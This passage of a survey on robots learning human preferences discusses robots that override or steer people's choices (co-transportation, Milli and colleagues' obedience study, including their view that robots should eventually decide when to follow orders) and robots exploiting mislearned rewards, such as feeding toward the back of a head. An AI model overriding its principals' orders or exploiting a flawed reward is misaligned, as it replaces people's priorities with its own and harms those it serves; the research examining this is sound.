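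The argument for steering depends on why the person has the preference. In the table example, the team's reward includes nothing for following the person's preference, which makes sense if they don't know about the sensor. But they may have a sore shoulder that makes walking backwards painful, and their resistance would look the same. If doing it their way is worth 5 to them, its total reward is 11 rather than 6, and a robot that persuades them to switch makes the team worse off.

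A similar problem affects Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and each route has a length and a risk of collision. The robot leads at first, while the model keeps track of how stubborn the person is becoming:

$$u_k=u_0\exp(d_k/\eta)$$

At each step $k$, the accumulated discomfort $d_k$ grows by the probability that the person wanted a different route. The larger $\eta$ is, the more patient the person. When $u_k$ passes 1, the robot starts following and never takes the lead again. Until then, it chooses the route with the lowest value of

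$$(1-u_k)\,J_{\text{robot}}+u_k\,J_{\text{person}}$$

where $J_{\text{robot}}$ is the cost by the robot's measure and $J_{\text{person}}$ is the expected cost as the person sees it. This is a weighted sum in which the person's view counts for more the longer they put up with the robot's choice. If $u_0=0.5$ and there is a 90% chance at every step that the person wanted another route, the robot gives way after 4 steps when $\eta=5$ and after 12 when $\eta=15$.

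To estimate $\eta$, Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading and asked when they would stop following it. They then simulated teams in four environments. Compared with always following the person, the robot's routes had a 1 to 3% lower cost with impatient people ($\eta=5$) and a 6 to 22% lower cost with patient people ($\eta=15$).

These savings are calculated with the robot's cost function, which doesn't include the person's discomfort. By that measure, a robot that never gave way would presumably do best. The model also treats the person's preference as a misjudgement of risk and distance. In the study, people tended to favour safer routes even when they were longer. They may have overestimated the danger, or they may have judged it correctly and given it more weight than the cost function does. Overriding their preference helps them if they misjudged the danger,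 but if the preference reflects their attitude to risk, it replaces their priorities with the robot's.

One of the simulations also shows how a robot can get the outcome it prefers by changing the person's options, without persuading them. The person initially wants to go through a different opening from the robot. By the time they take the lead, the team has moved so far that the robot's opening has become the better choice for them too, and they freely choose it.

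Mahmud and colleagues designed their method for teams that don't communicate directly. If the robot can speak, it can explain that it sees the door better when facing it, then respect the person's decision. The person can change their mind if they didn't know about the sensor, or explain why they won't, for example because they have a sore shoulder.

### Should the robot ever depart from an order?

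A person's order can differ from their preference, because people sometimes make a slip or misjudge the situation. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that notices such mistakes can serve a person better than one that always obeys.

In their model, the person knows the true reward and gives an order at each step. The robot, which shares that reward but doesn't know it, treats every order as evidence about what the person wants and then decides for itself what to do. Milli and colleagues measure the benefit as the autonomy advantage:

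$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a_R)-R(s,o)\big]$$

where $o$ is the order and $a_R$ is what the robot does. If the robot always obeys, $\Delta$ is 0. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the person, which acts on its average estimate of the reward, never has a negative expected advantage. Blind obedience is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes.

The pizza task shows how easily such a robot can overrule someone. Suppose it starts out considering cheese first and sauce first equally likely to be the person's preference, and the preferred sequence is worth 1 more to them than the other. With $\beta=2$, people ask for the sequence they prefer 88% of the time. If someone asks for the cheese first on two pizzas and the sauce first on the third, the robot still believes with 88% probability that they prefer cheese first, so it passes the cheese despite the third request. If that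 request was a slip, the person gets what they wanted. But they may be making the third pizza for a guest who prefers sauce first, and a robot with no feature for guests can't account for that.

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's features are wrong. Their simulated person had ten possible orders and cared about ten features, with randomly chosen weights. (Their rationality scale runs in the opposite direction, and their setting of 2 corresponds to $\beta=0.5$ here.) With the right features, the robot's advantage was positive and grew towards the maximum as the robot learned. Its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. The less rational the person, the larger the eventual advantage, but the longer the robot took to reach it. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Missing features made it less obedient than it should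 have been, and it sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders.

A robot that lacks a feature may be unable to explain some orders. For instance, if its only relevant feature is speed, no weight makes medium speed the best choice, so the robot will treat every request for medium speed as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

A robot can use the orders it receives to detect that its features are inadequate. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot using the weights that best fit its orders, within a generous limit on their size, will follow the first order it receives whenever any weights could make that order the best choice. In their test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checked whether it would have followed that order if it had learned from nothing else. If it often would not have, it treated its features as inadequate and went on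 obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

They also found that a robot that picks the best-fitting weights behaves the same even if it is wrong about how rational the person is. This result is less useful for a split reward, because it holds only when the robot learns the whole reward from the person's orders.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their experiments used only simulated people, and the reward did not account for how people feel when a robot ignores an order. In the table-carrying experiment, people trusted the insistent robot less, which suggests that this omission matters.

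For the third pizza, the robot can also ask, "Sauce first this time?" If it passes the cheese without asking, it has a 12% chance of losing 1 unit of preference reward, an expected loss of 0.12. Asking is therefore better whenever the interruption reduces the person's reward by less than 0.12.

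## What can make the learned preference wrong?

A robot that passes the cheese after someone has asked for the sauce on a guest's behalf is missing a feature for guests, and data from more pizzas won't add one. Other errors can also persist with unlimited data, because they come from what the robot assumes about the task and the person. One such assumption is a wrong rationality coefficient $\beta$, but the weights can be wrong even when $\beta$ is right.

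### Missing and neglected features

Someone who tends to take the nearer container, whatever is in it, has true weights of 0 on "cheese" and 1 on "nearer". With $\beta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, they take the nearer of two equally useful ingredients 73% of the time. A robot that measures only the cheese feature learns the following weights.

| How often the cheese is nearer | How often the person adds the cheese first | Weight the robot learns for "cheese" |
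|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 32% | −0.78 |

The learned weight describes the layout of the counter more than it describes the person. If someone rearranges the counter so that the cheese is no longer nearer, the robot will still favour it. Measuring both features isn't always enough to fix this. If the cheese is nearer every time, the two features always have the same value, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the choices equally well.

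One remedy is for the robot to learn less from behaviour it can't explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the objective, $\theta$. If no value of $\theta$ makes the push likely, the robot's belief shifts towards a low $\beta$, so the push barely changes its estimate of what the person wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presented an earlier version of the method, reports significantly less unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and no loss of performance with relevant ones.

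The method doesn't identify the missing feature, and it can fail to detect that one is missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may fit the input fairly well with the features it has and treat the rest as noise. That would happen with the pizza, because adding the cheese first 68% of the time looks exactly like a mild preference for cheese.

The person can also teach the robot a new feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, they move the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to the far side of the table. A neural network then learns a value that falls along each path. But moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from everything next to the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person keep the robot's motion fixed and move the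 object instead.

In one scene that Ngui and colleagues simulated, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned this from examples in which the robot moved. When the laptop moved and the robot's path stayed the same, a model with hand-built descriptions of where each object was relative to the gripper came close to the true feature. Two models that had to learn these relations themselves penalized too wide an area. The researchers generated all the examples and have not yet run a user study. The equivalent test for the pizza would be to swap the two containers and see whether the person's choice changes.

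The person teaching the robot can also pay too little attention to a feature that is on its list. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a method that sorts features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to 0. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs it expects to learn most from. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected features, because those are the ones the robot is now uncertain about.

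In simulation, this method beat standard question selection by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than using either alone. The researchers gave participants the objectives and gave the robot a correct list of neglected features, so the test was easier than learning an unknown personal taste.

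Explanations can also make the learned preference less accurate. If people judge only the distance to a person, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved quickly with explained questions and then got worse. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

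### A wrong goal reward

PIE, the algorithm for the pizza robot, treats the goal reward as known. If the goal is wrong, PIE has nowhere to put the error except in the preference. For two actions that differ by 1 in a single feature, the weight it learns from unlimited data satisfies

$$\lambda w_{\text{learned}}=\lambda w_{\text{true}}+\big(\Delta R^{\text{goal}}_{\text{true}}-\Delta R^{\text{goal}}_{\text{assumed}}\big)$$

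Suppose the robot assumes that adding cheese and adding sauce are each worth 1. The person has no preference about the order but knows that the sauce is still simmering, so adding it now is worth only 0.4. With $\beta=2$, they add the cheese first 77% of the time. The robot assigns both actions the same goal value, so with $\lambda=0.5$ it learns a weight of $0.6/0.5=1.2$ for "cheese first".

While the sauce is simmering, this does no harm because the two errors cancel. The robot scores cheese at $1+0.5\times1.2=1.6$ and sauce at 1, and the difference of 0.6 is correct. The next evening the sauce is ready, and fetching it first is worth 1. The cheese is at the back of the fridge, so fetching it first is worth only 0.5. The robot scores the cheese at 1.1 and the sauce at 1, so it fetches the cheese first and gives up 0.5 of goal reward for a preference the person never had.

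*Residual Reward Models* (2025) deliberately uses this cancellation. The designer supplies a rough reward, and the robot learns the remainder from human feedback. The method learned faster than earlier ones and still worked when the starting reward was flawed. This is useful if only the total reward matters, but the remainder mixes corrections to the goal with personal taste, so a robot can't safely reuse it for a different task.

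A robot could look for such errors by fitting the weights separately for different recipes or evenings. A real preference for cheese first should stay roughly the same, whereas the effect of a goal error should appear only when the sauce is simmering. This check isn't conclusive, because a real preference can also depend on the situation.

### Preferences that depend on context

Suppose someone dislikes having two ingredients out when the counter is cluttered (a weight of −2) but doesn't mind when it is clear (a weight of 0). If half of their choices come from each situation and $\beta\lambda=1$, a robot that ignores the difference will learn a weight of about −0.8, which is too weak for the cluttered counter and too strong for the clear one.

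Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu argue in *Context Matters* (2025) that in many such cases the preference stays the same and the situation changes how much a feature matters. A robot should keep its distance from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one, though the person cares equally about safety in both cases. A robot that treated hot and cold stoves as separate tasks would have to learn that concern twice.

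Their robot learns what they call calibrated features. A neural network takes an original feature, such as distance from the stove, together with the full state, and produces an adjusted value between 0 and 1. When the stove is cold, every distance should get the same value. The reward can then be a weighted sum of the adjusted features, with the same weights in every situation. For the cluttered counter, a single weight of −2 would be enough if the adjusted crowding feature stayed at 0 when the counter was clear.

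To train the network, the robot shows the person two situations and asks whether it respects a single named feature better in the first, better in the second, or equally in both. After this training, the method matched the alternatives' accuracy in simulation with a tenth as many preference questions. With 5 to 10 preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. The training took 100 questions for each calibrated feature, but the alternatives also got the same number of questions in advance.

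Twelve people then taught two features with 100 questions each. They rated the features trained on 25, 50 or 100 answers as significantly better matches for their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off after 50. Six participants broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The other six described five different variations, so a robot that used the most common pattern for everyone would have been wrong for half the participants. Participants judged the learned features on a screen, so the study doesn't show how well a robot would perform using them.

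The approach assumes that context changes how much a feature matters but not the direction of the preference. A guest who wants the sauce first doesn't fit that assumption.

### People who are still finding out what they want

Someone who is new to making pizza may try both orders before settling on one. PIE counts early and late choices equally. If a person with $\beta\lambda=1$ chooses at random ten times and then follows a true weight of 1 for the next ten, the expected choice frequencies give an estimated weight of about 0.47. Counting recent choices more heavily would reduce this error, but the estimate would rest on less data.

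Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a robot can help someone who is still learning. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between options with unknown average rewards, named after slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to use. Only the person finds out how good it was. The measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not always using the best option:

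$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the option used in round $t$.

A robot that assumes the person already knows what they want can make things worse. Suppose the robot always uses the option the person has suggested most often, and the person always suggests the one that has worked best so far. One bad result with the better option can lead the person to stop suggesting it, and the robot then has no reason to try it again. Chan and colleagues proved that such a team can stay with the worse option forever. If the robot sometimes tries each option, less and less often over time, the person can correct their first impression.

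They also found that people who do better alone aren't always easier to assist. Under the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", a person repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. If one order of toppings turns out well 80% of the time and the other 40%, someone working alone with this rule will use the worse order on a quarter of their pizzas, however long they continue. But the robot can work out from each suggestion exactly how the last pizza turned out, so it can in theory do as well as the best possible learner who sees every result.

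The table gives the average change in total reward when a robot helped five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, with four options and a reward of 0 or 1 per round.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of them | Robot that assumes they already know the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
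| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right model, because the training method found only an approximately optimal strategy for the robot. The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift was smaller when the person and the robot took turns, because the person's choices then took effect and were no longer only messages. The pizza task is more like this turn-taking version. All the people were simulated, and only what they knew changed from one round to the next.

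*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a learner without helping. It first considers a person whose average regret per step shrinks to zero. The observer can identify that person's best option by assuming it is the last one they chose. But no method can guarantee good estimates of how much each option is worth, because a person may settle on the best option in the same way whether it is slightly or much better than the others.

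If a person settles into noisy Boltzmann choices, an observer can recover the person's values from how often they choose each option, given $\beta$ and a fixed total for the rewards. When the reward combines a task goal with a learned preference and the two conflict, the robot needs to know how strong the preference is, as well as which option the person prefers.

### People who adapt to the robot

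The robot's actions can also change the person's behaviour. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the robot adapts to the person's feedback while the person responds to the robot, so the behaviour the robot learns from keeps shifting. In the table-carrying experiments, some people who had started with a different strategy switched to the robot's.

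Suppose a person would rather add the sauce first, but the robot has always brought the cheese first. The person now keeps the grater ready and starts with the cheese out of habit, even when both ingredients are within reach. If the robot initially considers weights of +1 and −1 equally likely, with $\beta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, three of these choices raise its belief in "cheese first" from 50% to 95%. It then keeps bringing the cheese first, which strengthens the habit.

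The robot can make a similar mistake if it is wrong about the person's options. If its arm hides the sauce and the person adds the cheese, PIE will record that they rejected the sauce, even though they couldn't see it. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the worst errors of this kind push the robot strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. A robot could reduce both problems by varying which ingredient it brings first and giving more weight to choices made when both ingredients are in plain view. Nobody has tested this in the pizza task, and the robot didn't adapt during that study.

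### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A robot that maximises a learned reward picks whatever scores highest, including behaviour the reward overrates. Suppose several movements are equally good, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reward will overrate the best-scoring of 10 movements by about 1.5 and the best-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2, so a more thorough search leads to larger errors.

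The errors can also be systematic. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons between pairs of movements. The networks correctly predicted most comparisons outside the training data. The researchers then trained robots to maximise either the learned reward or the true one.

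| Simulated task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every movement in the training data approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth. The correct reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth, but $-d$ fits the training data just as well. Both give −20 when the spoon is 20 centimetres in front of the mouth. When it is 20 centimetres behind, $-|d|$ still gives −20, but $-d$ gives +20, which is better than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

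In the feeding task, the bad behaviour scored 277 on the learned reward and the good behaviour only 124, so the fault lay in the reward and not in how well the robot maximised it. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin, but it did much better when the researchers removed inputs, such as joint speeds, that had no effect on the true reward. Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of how well the robot would perform.

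A known goal reward should give some protection, because the robot wouldn't have to learn that food belongs in the mouth. A mistaken preference reward could still outweigh the goal reward if $\lambda$ were large enough. Tien and colleagues learned the whole reward from comparisons, so their results don't show how much a separate goal reward would help. The pizza robot has only eight weights and a few actions, so it has far fewer ways to exploit an error than a robot arm with a neural-network reward.

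Tien and colleagues recommend training on a wider range of behaviour and asking for more feedback as the robot's behaviour changes. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) supports the first suggestion. It analysed three state-of-the-art reward models for robots and found that all of them gave too much reward to behaviour that people would penalise, including unsafe actions and shortcuts. The training data consisted mainly of successes, and adding even a modest number of real examples of bad behaviour improved the models' agreement with people.

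Collecting such data is awkward when a person is near the robot. Merker and colleagues showed people the robot's movements in simulation because arbitrary movements would be unsafe on a real arm, and a safety filter would have removed the behaviour that people needed to reject.

Another remedy is to ask for reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) pair each comparison with a short explanation, such as "avoids collisions", and train the reward to rely on features related to that explanation. When the accidental patterns in the training data no longer held, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. In new tasks, robots trained on it performed up to twice as well. Someone who said "it reached my mouth" could help rule out the reward that favoured the back of the head, if the system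 connected those words to the right feature.

### How much of the evidence comes from real users

According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on learning robot rewards from human preferences uses a programmed reward to answer the preference questions, because using real people costs too much. The remedies for wrong preferences have also had little testing on people. The assistive bandit and causal-confusion experiments used only simulated people, and the studies of calibrated features and targeted questions had 12 participants each.

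Coroiu and colleagues searched for work on human feedback in human-robot collaboration published between 2020 and 2025, and included 20 of the 199 records they screened. To qualify, a study had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the people. The review lists ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies whose participants didn't represent the groups the robots were meant for. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety. The search covered a single database and may have missed work that uses different terms.

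They also ran their own experiment on when to ask for feedback. People sorted crates in virtual reality while a robot carried the crates to and from their workstation. One group could open a feedback window whenever they liked, and the other got a prompt after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Both groups answered yes or no to whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback, leaving 23 in the first group and 21 in the second.

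| | Person chooses when | System asks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of positive responses | 78% | 93% |
| Change in the odds of a positive response for each extra point of perceived safety | about 2.9 times | about 1.1 times |

The last row comes from the published model estimates and uses a normalised score from a post-session questionnaire. People who felt less safe gave noticeably more negative feedback if they could choose when to respond, but hardly any more if the system asked. Prompting produced more data without a detectable increase in mental effort, but the extra answers were a poor indicator of how safe people felt. A robot that learned from them could easily treat its current distance as acceptable even when people felt unsafe.

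Part of the difference may come from the timing of the prompts, which appeared just after the robot completed a delivery. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts' wording may also have mattered, because the robots always stopped before a collision and so had in a sense kept enough distance. They also suggest that feedback people choose to give is more sensitive to physical danger. The evidence for this is weak because the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero and the printed estimate is in the opposite direction.

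The robot followed a fixed navigation program and did not learn from people's answers. The experiment therefore shows that timing affects what feedback reveals, but not whether better-timed feedback would have taught the robot to keep a distance that people found comfortable.
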